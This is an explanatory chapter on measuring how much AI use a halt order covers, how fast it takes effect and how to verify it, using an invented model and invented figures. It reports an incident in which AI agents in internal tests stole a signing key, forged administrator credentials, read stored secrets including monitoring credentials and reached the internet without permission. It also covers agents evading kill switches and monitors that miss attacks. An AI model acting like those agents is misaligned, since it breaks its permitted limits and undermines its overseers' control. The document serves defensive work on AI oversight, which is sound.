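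The formula for coverage weights each surface by its use:

Coverage = Σ(uᵢ × cᵢ) ÷ Σuᵢ

Here uᵢ is the amount of use on surface i, and cᵢ is 1 if a control exists there and 0 if it doesn't.

The earlier rough count for Harrow attributed 15 million of its 100 million hourly requests to customers' own servers. Suppose the developer makes a proper inventory and discovers that 7 million of those 15 million actually come from its own staff and internal agents. All these figures are invented.

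| Surface | Share of use | Control exists | Somebody has exercised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own services | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud A | 15% | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud B | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Developer's internal use | 7% | Yes | No |
| Customers' own servers | 8% | No | No |

Harrow's coverage is 60 + 15 + 10 + 7 = 92%. An unweighted count would give four out of five surfaces, or 80%, because it would treat the customers' servers as being as important as the developer's main service.

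Only the first three rows, which account for 85% of use, have a control that somebody has tested. This lower figure can be called tested coverage, and a developer should always publish it beside the higher one. A control counts as tested only if an authorised person has used it on that surface and somebody has confirmed that inference there stopped. A written procedure isn't enough. If cloud A has tested its control in only one region, only that region's traffic belongs in the 85%.

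The other seven points rest on the developer's confidence that it can stop its own machines. That confidence may well be justified, but OpenAI had good reason to be just as confident in July and still overlooked a version of its model for six days.

The main gap is the customers' servers, which the Kill Switch Act wouldn't cover. A bank that runs Harrow on its own machines for its own staff doesn't offer the model to third parties, so the bill doesn't treat it as a covered company. Technology may eventually help. Perez describes proposals for processors that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator renews their authorisation. But Barnett and colleagues, in their paper on the technical means for a halt, rated such controls low in readiness in 2025, a grade they gave to ideas without even a functional prototype. In the meantime, Harrow's developer could write a stop clause into its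 contracts and ask customers to practise using it. Customers who did so would move from the bottom row into tested coverage.

The answer also depends on what one counts as use. Requests are a convenient unit, but an internal research agent may work for hours on a single request. Suppose each internal request to Harrow takes ten times as much computing as a customer's. Measured by computing, internal use is then 70 units out of 163, or 43% of the total. Coverage rises to 95%, but tested coverage falls from 85% to 52%, because internal use is the largest untested surface and now makes up much more of the total. If the worry is runaway agents, the computing figure is more informative.

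Revenue figures are no good as weights, even though accountants have already checked them, because prices differ between channels and internal use earns nothing, so it would be left out. They are still useful for showing how quickly an inventory goes out of date. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, compared with 11% in 2023, so a three-year-old inventory would badly understate the resellers.

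### Estimating the surfaces that nobody listed

The rows in Harrow's table group together dozens of separate deployments, such as individual cloud regions and customers' installations, and the developer may not know about all of them. It can estimate how many it has missed by making two independent inventories and seeing how much they overlap. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by marking one catch, releasing it and checking how many marked fish turn up in the next.

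Suppose the finance department finds 40 deployments of Harrow in its billing records. A network team that hasn't seen the finance list finds 30 in its traffic records, and 24 deployments appear in both. Together the teams have seen 40 + 30 − 24 = 46. The network team found 24 of the 40 on the billing list, or 60%. If it is equally good at finding deployments in general, its 30 are 60% of the true total, which is therefore about 50:

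Estimated total = (40 × 30) ÷ 24 = 50

About four deployments are probably missing from both lists. This estimate is rough because chance affects how much the lists overlap, and the usual error formula gives a range of about 46 to 55 deployments in total. The estimate also doesn't account for how much each deployment is used. Four small pilot projects would barely change Harrow's coverage, but a single forgotten contract with a large call centre could change it a lot.

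The formula works only if appearing on one list makes a deployment neither more nor less likely to appear on the other. Large customers tend to appear on both, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. In the worst case, both teams start from the same customer database. All 30 of the network team's deployments might then already be on the finance list, and the formula would give 40 × 30 ÷ 30 = 40. The inventory would appear complete because the teams used the same source, even if that source omitted some deployments.

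Internal use causes the opposite error. Suppose five of the six deployments that only the network team found are internal. Nobody would bill for those, so their absence from the finance list isn't evidence about how thorough that list is. Without them, the finance list has 40 deployments, the network team found 25, and 24 appear in both. The estimate is then about 42 external deployments, of which the teams have found 41. The developer should count internal deployments separately, perhaps by comparing its job schedulers with its records of who has opened the weights.

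The method cannot count deliberately hidden copies because it assumes that every deployment has some chance of appearing on each list. A thief who has stolen Harrow's weights pays no bill and will take care to stay out of the developer's network records. If there were 20 such copies, the counts would still be 40, 30 and 24, and the estimate would still be 50 instead of the correct 70. The method also fails when a company lies about which model it is running, a threat Ansari considers. Ansari rates none of the twenty mechanisms as adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

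Better statistics won't fix this. Barnett and colleagues list protected whistleblower channels, data centre inspections and espionage among the ways to detect secret AI work. Any of these might reveal a hidden copy, but a tip-off about one copy gives no estimate of how many others exist. The right way to report Harrow's result is "about 50 deployments, not counting any deliberately hidden".

### Models that anyone can download

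Some developers release open weights, which *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines as trained weights released for anyone to download and run. The developer can later remove the file from its website and ask platforms to do the same, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

These models are close to the best. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the usual lag at about four months. Raschka adds that closed developers may have reached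 the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be longer.

Raschka's scores are also relevant to the June withdrawal. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than Fable 5, and Amazon's open model Ergo, released on 1 December, roughly equals it. Within five months of Fable 5's release, anyone could download a model with a better overall score than the one the US government had acted to stop. The comparison is only approximate, because the government was concerned about hacking ability, which an overall score doesn't measure.

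Some people conclude that a halt is futile because, if the closed models stop, anyone who wants to do harm can switch to a copy of an open model that no order reaches, while hospitals and other law-abiding users lose their tools. Ansari cites work arguing that capable open models have made governing AI through a few large cloud companies partly obsolete. Barnett and colleagues, who want governments to be able to halt AI, accept much of this. They think preventing the use of powerful weights becomes very hard once the weights are public, and that their spread could make control impossible.

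The opposing argument is that someone who has the file still needs large numbers of specialised chips to run it for millions of people, and the buildings that house those chips use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. Many people already use open models through companies that an official could contact. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts such models, processes over 40 trillion tokens (small chunks of text) a day. That is twice the volume that OpenAI's programming interface handled at the end of March.

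Both arguments are right, but about different dangers, and the size of the models shows which dangers a halt could reduce. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, according to the label in Raschka's gallery of models. At one byte each, they need roughly 1.1 terabytes of fast memory. That is far more than an ordinary laptop has, but a single server with eight of the larger data-centre chips can hold it and fit in an office. So a halt that reached every commercial host could end most large-scale use of a model like Ergo, but could do very little about a criminal group with one good server. Smaller models are even harder to reach. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone with no signal. No halt order could stop that model, but there would be no reason to stop it.

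Counting chips can at least set an upper limit on hidden use of the largest models. Suppose a country has imported a million AI chips, and inspectors can account for 900,000 of them in registered data centres. The remaining 100,000 could run at most 12,500 eight-chip servers. That is still a lot of servers, but finding more of the chips would lower the limit. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues rated tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres as technically ready. They rated controls on consumer computers as far from ready, so the limit wouldn't apply to models small enough to run at home.

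The main coverage figure should exclude downloadable copies because it would otherwise depend too heavily on guesses about their use. Suppose Harrow has an open-weight rival called Tiller, which answers 30 million requests an hour on commercial hosts with working halt controls, plus an unknown number on private machines. If private machines answer 5 million, the two models' combined coverage is 122 million out of 135 million requests, or 90%. If they answer 50 million, coverage is 68%. Nobody can say which is right, and whoever publishes the figure will be tempted to choose the smaller guess.

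An honest account would have three separate lines. The first would give Harrow's 92% and 85%, and the second would give the coverage and tested coverage for Tiller's hosted use. The third, for Tiller's private copies, would have no percentage and would instead state how far Tiller is behind the best closed models, what hardware one copy needs and how many suitable chips the inspectors can't account for.

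## Measuring the time from warning to halt

Once a developer has an inventory, it can time how long each surface takes to stop. But much of the delay in a halt comes before anyone starts shutting a surface down, while people notice the danger, work out which system is causing it and argue about what to do. Each stage needs its own start and end times, because a single figure for the whole interval doesn't show which stage to speed up.

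### Seven stages and the records that time them

| Stage | Record of when it ended | How to time it without stopping anything |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the danger | First alert in the monitoring log | Replay a recorded incident or plant a simulated one |
| Trace it to a system | First entry in the incident file that names the model | Give investigators the traces left by a planted agent |
| Decide | Signed decision, with the hour | Hold an unannounced tabletop exercise |
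| Send and authenticate the order | Each recipient's acknowledgement | Send a drill order that recipients check but don't carry out |
| Carry it out on each surface | Log of the command that closed access | Only in part, on a spare copy of the model |
| End running tasks | Job scheduler's entry for the last task | Only in part, with artificial tasks |
| Confirm | Traffic counts and test requests from outside | Time how long routine counts take to reach the official who needs them |

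An exercise can time five of these stages without interrupting customers. Engineers can practise the other two, carrying out the order and ending the running tasks, on a spare copy of the service that nobody is using. But the copy may run on a handful of servers while the real service runs on thousands, so the measured time is probably too short.

Noticing a danger is also hard to time, because monitors miss some dangers altogether. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight every time. An average detection time can include only detected attacks, so it could look good here despite the 20 that were never caught. A developer should publish the share of attacks its monitoring missed alongside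 the average.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that suspicious activity passes through before a person responds. The first uses probes that read signals inside the model as it runs, and the later ones use AI systems to review and investigate. OpenAI tests these layers on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, which is a sensible way to measure how quickly they detect a problem. But replaying a past incident can be too easy a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the July agents broke into Hugging Face. By then, OpenAI had used hindsight from that incident to improve its detection of the same kinds of behaviour. An incident that the monitors' designers had never studied would be a fairer test.

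The decision to halt can take a long time because nobody has agreed what should trigger it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for when an AI system that has escaped human oversight should set off an emergency response. Companies' safety frameworks also differed on how to escalate such a case. The report recommends written escalation protocols, regular exercises and closer coordination between developers and governments.

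Mengesha makes a more ambitious proposal in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a time-stamped plan with a public authority, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The plans would prepare everyone for a crisis. They would also help with measurement, because an examiner could compare what a cloud provider promised with what it did in a drill. Somebody should also occasionally phone each duty desk in the inventory at three in the morning, to measure how long it takes to reach a person who can act without shutting anything down.

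Running tasks need their own stage because they can be long: OpenAI describes models that may act over hours, days or even weeks. If an operator lets every task finish, the halt takes as long as the longest task. Cutting tasks off is faster but may leave a payment incomplete or a database partly updated. A reasonable compromise is to give each task a few minutes to save its work before forcing it to stop, and the plan should state how many minutes.

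Ending the tasks may leave behind programs and accounts that the agents set up. After OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, its responders had to shut down six bundles of these programs and remove 22 administrator accounts. They deleted one of the accounts more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs, according to times in OpenAI's technical report. An account does no inference, so it doesn't affect the time to halt, but somebody should time the clean-up too.

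### Where the clock starts

The time from warning to halt often depends on which event counts as the first warning. On 19 July, an alert reached OpenAI at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes later, at 17:37. But in late May, an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. Counted from then, the interval is nearly eight weeks.

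Both figures are useful. The shorter one measures how fast a security team reacts to an alarm, and the longer one measures how well the company recognises a bad sign when an employee sees it. A company that chooses its starting point after an incident will be tempted to publish only the shorter figure, so it should set the rule in writing beforehand. The safest rule is to publish the time to halt from each of three points: the earliest sign in the records, the first alert that reached somebody with the power to pause the system, and the order to halt.

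The 5 hours and 34 minutes also show why the early stages should be timed. By 14:43, while the investigation was under way, the agents had got into a store of passwords and keys and read 956 entries, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The published timeline has no entry for the decision to stop, so an outsider can't tell whether the afternoon was spent tracing the activity or getting approval, and slow tracing and slow approval have different remedies.

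The time from warning to halt is much easier to measure in an exercise than in a real incident, because the examiners planted the first sign and know exactly when they did it.

### How the stop spreads across surfaces

This example again uses Harrow, the invented model, and all the figures are invented too. Since the slow noon order in the first example, Harrow's developer has finished the inventory and agreed on contacts with the cloud providers and the customers who run their own copies. One night, an alert that already names Harrow reaches the duty officer. Officials take 50 minutes to decide on a halt and deliver the order to every operator. Each operator then needs time to carry out the order, including time to check that it is genuine. For simplicity, each surface stops all at once.

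| Surface | Share of use | Minutes after delivery | Minutes after the warning | Total stopped by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own services | 60% | 5 | 55 | 60% |
| Developer's internal use | 7% | 15 | 65 | 67% |
| Cloud A | 15% | 25 | 75 | 82% |
| Cloud B | 10% | 45 | 95 | 92% |
| Customers' own servers | 8% | 360 | 410 | 100% |

The last two columns form a stop-time curve, which gives the share stopped at each moment after the warning:

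S(t) = sum of the shares wᵢ for every surface where D + tᵢ ≤ t

Here D is the 50 minutes before delivery, wᵢ is a surface's share of use and tᵢ is the time it needs after delivery. The time to halt a given share of use is the earliest t at which S(t) reaches that share. For Harrow, this is 55 minutes for half of use, 95 minutes for 90%, and 410 minutes, or nearly seven hours, for 99%. The last figure is so high because the customers' servers account for 8% of use, so the halted share can't pass 92% until they stop.

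A complete halt takes D plus the largest tᵢ, however fast everyone else is. The developer could cut its five minutes to five seconds without changing the time to reach 90% or 99%. If cloud B saved 20 minutes, the shutdown would reach 90% at 75 minutes instead of 95. Halving the 50 minutes of deciding and delivering would make every row 25 minutes earlier, which is more than most engineering work would save. But reaching 99% in under six hours would require a faster way to stop the customers' servers.

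Harrow's average stopping time, weighted by use, is 91 minutes, but that figure does not show the differences between systems. At 91 minutes, cloud B is still running, and the customers' servers will run for more than five hours longer. Those extra hours matter more than the servers' 8% share of use suggests, because displaced users can move to them.

Tasks that are already running can also delay the last part of the curve. Suppose the developer blocks new work within five minutes but lets existing tasks finish, and 2% of the use on its own services comes from agents with at least eight hours left to run. Those agents account for only 1.2% of Harrow's total use, but because of them, the share stopped would be 98.8% when the customers' servers go off at 410 minutes, still short of 99%.

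Averages mislead in the same way when an operator repeats a drill. Suppose cloud B runs 20 drills. Eighteen take 40 minutes, and two take five hours because the only engineer with the right credentials is asleep. The average is 66 minutes, but on those two nights Harrow would not have reached 90% until 350 minutes after the warning. A delay that long on one night in ten is too frequent to ignore, especially if an attacker can choose the night. Cloud B should publish its slowest drill time alongside its typical one and explain what caused the delay.

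### What the companies have built

In August 2026 OpenAI said that responders to its most severe internal alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. This is a good rule because it limits the time for deciding and makes stopping the default when people are unsure. OpenAI's longer-term aim is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". In September the company told two members of Congress that it was building automated shutdown, but the process still relied on people, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*.

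By November OpenAI had a central stop system for its research computers that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the system works. A monitor sends it the ID of a job that must stop. The next time that job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and blocks the request. The delay can reach 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions, which takes time to update. Depending on the risk, the monitor can raise an alert or pause the job.

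Under the August rule and the November system, if responders use their full 30 minutes and the stop takes its full 35 seconds, the stop accounts for roughly 2% of the wait. OpenAI is working to make the stop instant, but ruling out false alarms faster would save far more time, at least in cases that still go to a person.

A tester would also need to settle two small differences between the descriptions. OpenAI counts from the decision, whereas 凤凰网 counts from the moment the system receives the instruction, and an engineer could lose several minutes between the two while looking for the right job number. OpenAI also says the system connects every research workload that runs a model, while 凤凰网 reports that it covers all work on the most advanced models and is still expanding to other research. This difference could matter because the version OpenAI overlooked in July had little traffic.

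A system like this would cut Harrow's time for internal use from 15 minutes to 35 seconds. The 90% and 99% figures wouldn't change, but the system would still be worth having because the July agents were running in internal tests. OpenAI's public services have a separate, more centralised design with their own means of taking a model down, according to 凤凰网, so the 35 seconds shouldn't be quoted for ChatGPT.

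Other products act on the agent and leave the model running. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Axios reports that, according to the vendor, the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), relying on a press release from the AI chipmaker NVIDIA, describes an NVIDIA platform that confines each agent to an isolated environment and can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave. Separate hardware is a sensible choice, because an agent that takes over its own machine would still not control the machine that can isolate it.

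These are vendors' claims, which a buyer could test by planting an agent with instructions to keep working and timing its last successful action. Even a product that isolated an agent within a millisecond would shorten only one stage, and only for agents that its owner had enrolled. This time doesn't belong in Harrow's curve, which counts only stops of the model itself.

### A fast switch can also stop the wrong thing

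In July, OpenAI's agents stole a signing key, used it to forge an administrator's credentials, and got into one of the company's internal services. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), whose title states a common objection, opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its controllers. The article treats this scenario as science fiction that makes for bad policy, but the July incident shows that parts of it are no longer very far-fetched.

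That incident strengthens the objection. If a halt control accepts the same credentials as everything else, an agent or a criminal who steals them can cancel a halt order or issue one, perhaps against a hospital's model or the model that monitors the agent. The keys for halt orders should therefore be kept on separate machines that no AI agent can reach.

A faster halt makes a mistaken order more harmful because it leaves less time to catch the mistake. Suppose the order to halt Harrow is a forgery, and the developer finds out 70 minutes after the false warning. The developer's services and internal use, which make up 67% of the total, have already stopped. Clouds A and B haven't acted yet, so a phone call could still prevent the halt there. If both had stopped within a minute of delivery, only the customers' servers would be left to save. An exercise should therefore also measure how long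 it takes to cancel an order and to bring a surface back after a false one.

Slowing down the shutdown process is poor protection against unauthorized orders, because an attacker who has the right key can trigger a slow shutdown too. It is better to verify that the order is genuine and measure how well the verification works.

The quickest way to check a halt order is by its digital signature. Only someone with a secret key can produce one, and a computer can verify it in a fraction of a second. But the signature proves only that somebody used the key. The operator also has to know whether the sender has legal power over this model, in this country. Blycha and colleagues make a similar point about AI agents, whose credentials can show that they are technically authorised without showing that they have legal authority. The number of possible senders is growing. Constantin notes that the European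 Commission has been able to require a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market since 2 August 2026. The American bills would add other senders. An operator should identify the possible senders, and exchange keys and telephone numbers with them, before any order arrives.

The slower checks involve people, such as ringing the sender back on a number already on file or asking a second official to approve. They catch forgeries that a signature check misses, but they take time, and an exercise can measure both the forgeries caught and the delay. The examiners send a mixture of genuine and false drill orders without telling the staff which is which. A false order might be a convincing letter with no signature, a repeat of an old order, or an order signed with a key that the examiners pretend to have stolen. In the drill, the last command in the procedure only records the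 time and does not cut anyone off. The genuine orders are essential, because an operator could otherwise score perfectly by refusing everything. The examiners also need a code word that ends the exercise at once, in case a real order arrives during it.

Suppose the examiners send cloud B 40 false orders (these figures are also invented). If staff check only the signature, they act on six of the 40, or 15%. If they also call back, they act on one, or 2.5%, but the call adds 20 minutes. Without the call, Harrow would reach 90% at 75 minutes instead of 95 minutes.

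Whether the call is worth the 20-minute delay depends on how often false orders arrive. Real emergencies may come once in several years, but hoaxes could be much more common. If cloud B receives 12 convincing false orders a year and its staff handle them as they did in the exercise, it will wrongly stop Harrow nearly twice a year without the call and about once every three years with it. Most customers would choose the call. Mengesha warns that false positives erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards. After a second wrongful halt in one year, cloud B's staff would probably hesitate over a real order.

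The system itself can also cause a wrongful halt. OpenAI built its research stop system so that if it fails or somebody tampers with it, the computers refuse all requests that depend on it until it recovers. An agent therefore can't escape a halt by breaking the switch, but an ordinary software crash also stops the research. An AI company can tolerate losing an afternoon of work, but the same design in an ambulance dispatch centre could kill someone. The count of wrongful activations should include halts caused by faults as well as those caused by forged orders.

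The strictness of the check can therefore vary with the surface. Similarly, Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends different measures for different kinds of incident. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers that are quick to reset, like trading halts on a stock exchange. For an AI that is deliberately working against its controllers, he recommends measures that people authorise and escalate step by step. But nobody may know which kind of incident it is in the first half hour, and he accepts that some incidents may move faster than people can decide.

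In that first half hour, the harm a pause would do is easier to judge than motive. Harrow's developer can pause its internal agents on a single unverified alert, because a false alarm wastes only some research time. The cloud providers could accept one signature for a pause that expires after an hour unless a second official confirms it, provided they exempt customers like the dispatch centre, for which an hour's pause is too long. Only an order to stop Harrow everywhere, with no end date, would have to wait for the call back.

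## Measuring how much of the targeted AI use actually stopped

An operator who has checked a halt order and acted on it will report that the model has stopped. That could mean that someone sent the command, that customers can no longer use the model, or that no computer is still running it. Suppose cloud B refuses all new requests to Harrow, the invented model, at midnight, but takes until 4 a.m. to translate the 200,000 documents already in its queue. The command went out and customers lost access at midnight, but the model kept running for four more hours.

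AI use counts toward the share stopped only if inference has ended. The public evidence about real halts mostly concerns the other two claims. For example, Willison's log shows only when Anthropic closed his access to Fable 5.

### Share stopped and residual inference

The share stopped compares the use that continues with the use that would normally take place at that time:

S(t) = 1 − R(t) ÷ B(t)

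Here R(t) is the rate at which the target is still running at time t, and B(t) is the baseline, its usual rate at the same hour on the same day of the week. The choice of baseline can greatly change the result. Suppose Harrow normally handles 100 million requests an hour at noon and 40 million at 3 a.m. A halt order arrives at noon, and at 3 a.m. the next morning Harrow is still handling 20 million an hour. Its use is down 80% from the noon rate but only 50% from the usual 3 a.m. rate, because use would have fallen overnight without the order.

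The hour just before the order is also a poor baseline, because people may rush to finish work if they hear rumours of a halt. The median for the same hour and weekday over the past several weeks is safer, but a new model has no such history. Fable 5 came out on a Tuesday and went offline that Friday, so there was no earlier Friday to compare it with. Anthropic could have scaled the daily pattern of an older Claude model to Fable 5's traffic, which would have given a rough baseline but a better one than none.

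Residual inference, the total that runs after the order, is the area under the curve of continuing use on a graph:

Residual inference = ∫ R(t) dt, from delivery of the order until the last surface stops

A convenient unit for Harrow is the full-rate minute, the amount of inference Harrow does in one minute when every surface is running normally. The stop times below are the invented ones from the earlier timing example.

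| Surface | Share of use | Minutes until it stops | Full-rate minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own services | 60% | 5 | 3.00 |
| Developer's internal use | 7% | 15 | 1.05 |
| Cloud A | 15% | 25 | 3.75 |
| Cloud B | 10% | 45 | 4.50 |
| Customers' own servers | 8% | 360 | 28.80 |
| Total | 100% | | 41.10 |

After the order is delivered, Harrow does the equivalent of 41.1 minutes of full-rate work, or about 68 million requests. The customers' servers carry only 8% of normal use but account for 28.8 of those minutes, or 70%. Halving the six hours customers take to stop would cut the total by more than 14 minutes, compared with three minutes if the developer stopped its own services instantly.

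These figures assume that traffic on each surface stays level until it closes, but some displaced users would move to surfaces that were still open. If they raised the load on the customers' servers from 8% to 12% of Harrow's normal total once cloud B had closed, the extra use would add 12.6 full-rate minutes over 315 minutes, for a total of 53.7. The share stopped over those hours would be 88% instead of 92%. An estimate based only on closing times would miss this, so the traffic has to be measured too.

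### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's logs | How much the model ran on each channel, minute by minute | Work that bypasses the logging software, and anything the provider leaves out |
| Test requests from outsiders | Whether an ordinary customer still gets an answer | Internal use, private servers and queued jobs |
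| Network traffic | Whether answers are leaving a data centre | Work whose results stay inside |
| Processor activity | Whether the chips are busy | Which model is keeping them busy |
| Power draw | Whether the chips are busy, without relying on the operator's software | Which model is running, and small jobs in a large building |
| On-site inspection | Whether particular machines are off or disconnected | Machines elsewhere, and what a running machine is doing |

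Provider logs are the only one of these that can supply R(t) directly. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all record the tokens used by each request, which is better than counting requests because some requests need far more computing than others. Their location records are weaker, because they show the region that admitted and routed a request but not the hardware that ran it. Some logs also expire, such as OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs, which it keeps for 30 days by default. A halt order should therefore require every provider to save its minute-by-minute counts immediately.

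An operator that wants to look obedient can alter its logs. Logs can also mislead an honest operator, because the same software often both admits requests and records them. If an internal job reaches the model by another route, that software neither blocks nor logs it, so the log shows a complete stop while the job keeps running. This matters for the AI Kill Switch Act because its compliance check could rest on the company's system data alone.

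Outsiders can test a halt without anyone's permission by sending the model requests. After Fable 5 was withdrawn, AI Pulse's *Claude Fable 5 Status*, a public monitoring page, reported the results of checks every five minutes on Anthropic's own interface and on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. But testers have to know which model answered. LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended*, a notice from another such service, said that requests naming Fable 5 would return an error and that automatic routing would skip it, so customers who let the service choose would get an answer from a different model.

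A dishonest reseller could also keep selling the halted model under another name. Researchers have developed ways to identify a model from its answers. *KBF* (2026) describes a method that asks for facts at the edge of a model's knowledge and compares the replies with ones recorded earlier. It found that 7 of 28 unofficial services gave answers inconsistent with the model they advertised. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that uses 200 requests and costs less than 16 cents in fees. When a seller used another model for 10% of the replies, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The test is meant to catch sellers who substitute one model for another, whereas a halt examiner would be looking for the halted model behind a false name. The examiner should therefore try the test in a drill, and must record Harrow's answers before the model is shut off, because nobody can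 question it afterward.

Test requests can't reach internal use, so an examiner has to monitor the data centre itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that captures all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. This would detect answers sent to customers, but an AI agent doing research inside the data centre might send nothing out. Devices closer to the chips would detect more, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says they are harder to install. It also suggests they may be able to check that most of a cluster's memory holds certain data, such as random numbers. This could show that the chips aren't running a model, because a model can't run on chips whose memory is full of other data. However, the chips couldn't do other work during the check.

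An examiner can measure a chip's power draw and electrical current without trusting the operator's software. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest recording a chip's power draw while an inspector confirms that it is doing approved work, and later checking that the readings still match. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one NVIDIA chip with a sensor clamped around its supply cable. Idling and inference were approved, and training was forbidden. The monitor caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with approved inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

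That result is impressive, but it addresses a different question. The method would be easiest to apply to a halt that requires chips to sit idle, since any work would then be suspicious. But chips are expensive, and an operator that stops Harrow will probably use them for a permitted model. The readings would then show a busy chip doing inference, just as they did before the halt. Kimpson didn't test whether current can reveal which model a chip is serving, and his own model had 168 million weights, which is tiny by commercial standards. Measuring a whole building is harder still. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests its method on simulated power readings because real ones weren't available, and it also looks for training.

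Kimpson also found that a monitor can fail without any visible sign. When he set it up with an incomplete recording of the approved work, one version missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarms on approved work. An examiner can often find such a failure by testing the monitor on something it should detect. The broken monitor flagged only 0.17% of readings from ordinary, undisguised training, while the working one flagged all of them. For a halt, this means running Harrow on a test machine and confirming that the meter detects it before treating a lack of alarms as evidence that the halt is working. This check can still miss some failures. When Kimpson included a little training in the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor still caught ordinary training but completely missed one kind of hidden training.

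The best evidence that a rack has been shut down is an inspector's account of watching a technician disconnect it. Barnett and colleagues rate continuous monitoring of data centres, by inspectors or tamper-resistant cameras, as technically ready, and rate software monitoring of chips as far from ready and easier to subvert. But inspectors can't be everywhere, and they learn little by looking at a rack that is still running.

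For each surface, an examiner should combine two sources that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Logs and outside tests would work well together for Harrow's public services. For its internal use, the examiner could combine the developer's logs with power readings and a few unannounced visits. The customers' servers are the hardest to check, because there may be hundreds of sites and the developer may have no right to enter any of them.

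### What 300 unanswered requests prove

Suppose testers send 300 requests to Harrow through randomly chosen channels after the halt, and none gets an answer. The share of requests still being answered could be zero, or small enough for the testers to have missed it. If 1% of requests still succeeded, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, and it would be lower for any larger share.

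Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the general formula for small drug trials in which no patient has a side effect:

Upper limit = 1 − α^(1/n)

Here n is the number of tests and α is the accepted risk of being wrong. With n = 300 and α = 0.05, the upper limit is 0.99%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the share still served is below about 1%. One answer among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests, all unanswered.

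The limit covers only the surfaces that the testers sampled. Outsiders can reach Harrow's public services and the two clouds, which carry 85% of its use, but not its internal use or the customers' servers. If all 300 requests fail, up to 1% of that 85% (850,000 requests an hour) may still be running, and so may all of the other 15%. Nearly 16% of Harrow's normal use could therefore be continuing, plus any use through surfaces missing from the inventory.

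The formula also assumes that the requests are independent and that the testers choose channels in proportion to their traffic. Three hundred requests from one account in one city are closer to a single test, because blocking that account would make them all fail. Checking AI Pulse's two channels every five minutes would produce 300 results in 12.5 hours, but they would describe only the average for those two channels over that time. Testers should use many accounts and regions, and keep some of the accounts secret so that a provider can't block only the testers.

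Testers also need to know why a request failed, because a busy server and a halted model can both leave it unanswered. LLM Gateway returned an error message saying that Fable 5 had been deactivated, which is more informative than a timeout. As a precaution, testers can send the same number of requests to a model that should still be working. If those fail too, they may have measured a network fault.

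### Actions that outlast the model

An action that an agent has already requested can go through after the model stops, as with the wholesaler's order for 400 pallets. A program that an agent wrote and scheduled may run every night for months without using the model again. None of this is inference, so the share stopped can be 100% while the effects of earlier use continue.

Financial regulators have dealt with a similar problem in automated trading. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the rules on algorithmic trading, requires an investment firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of the unexecuted orders it has sent to an exchange. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Without that information, nobody could cancel a particular agent's orders.

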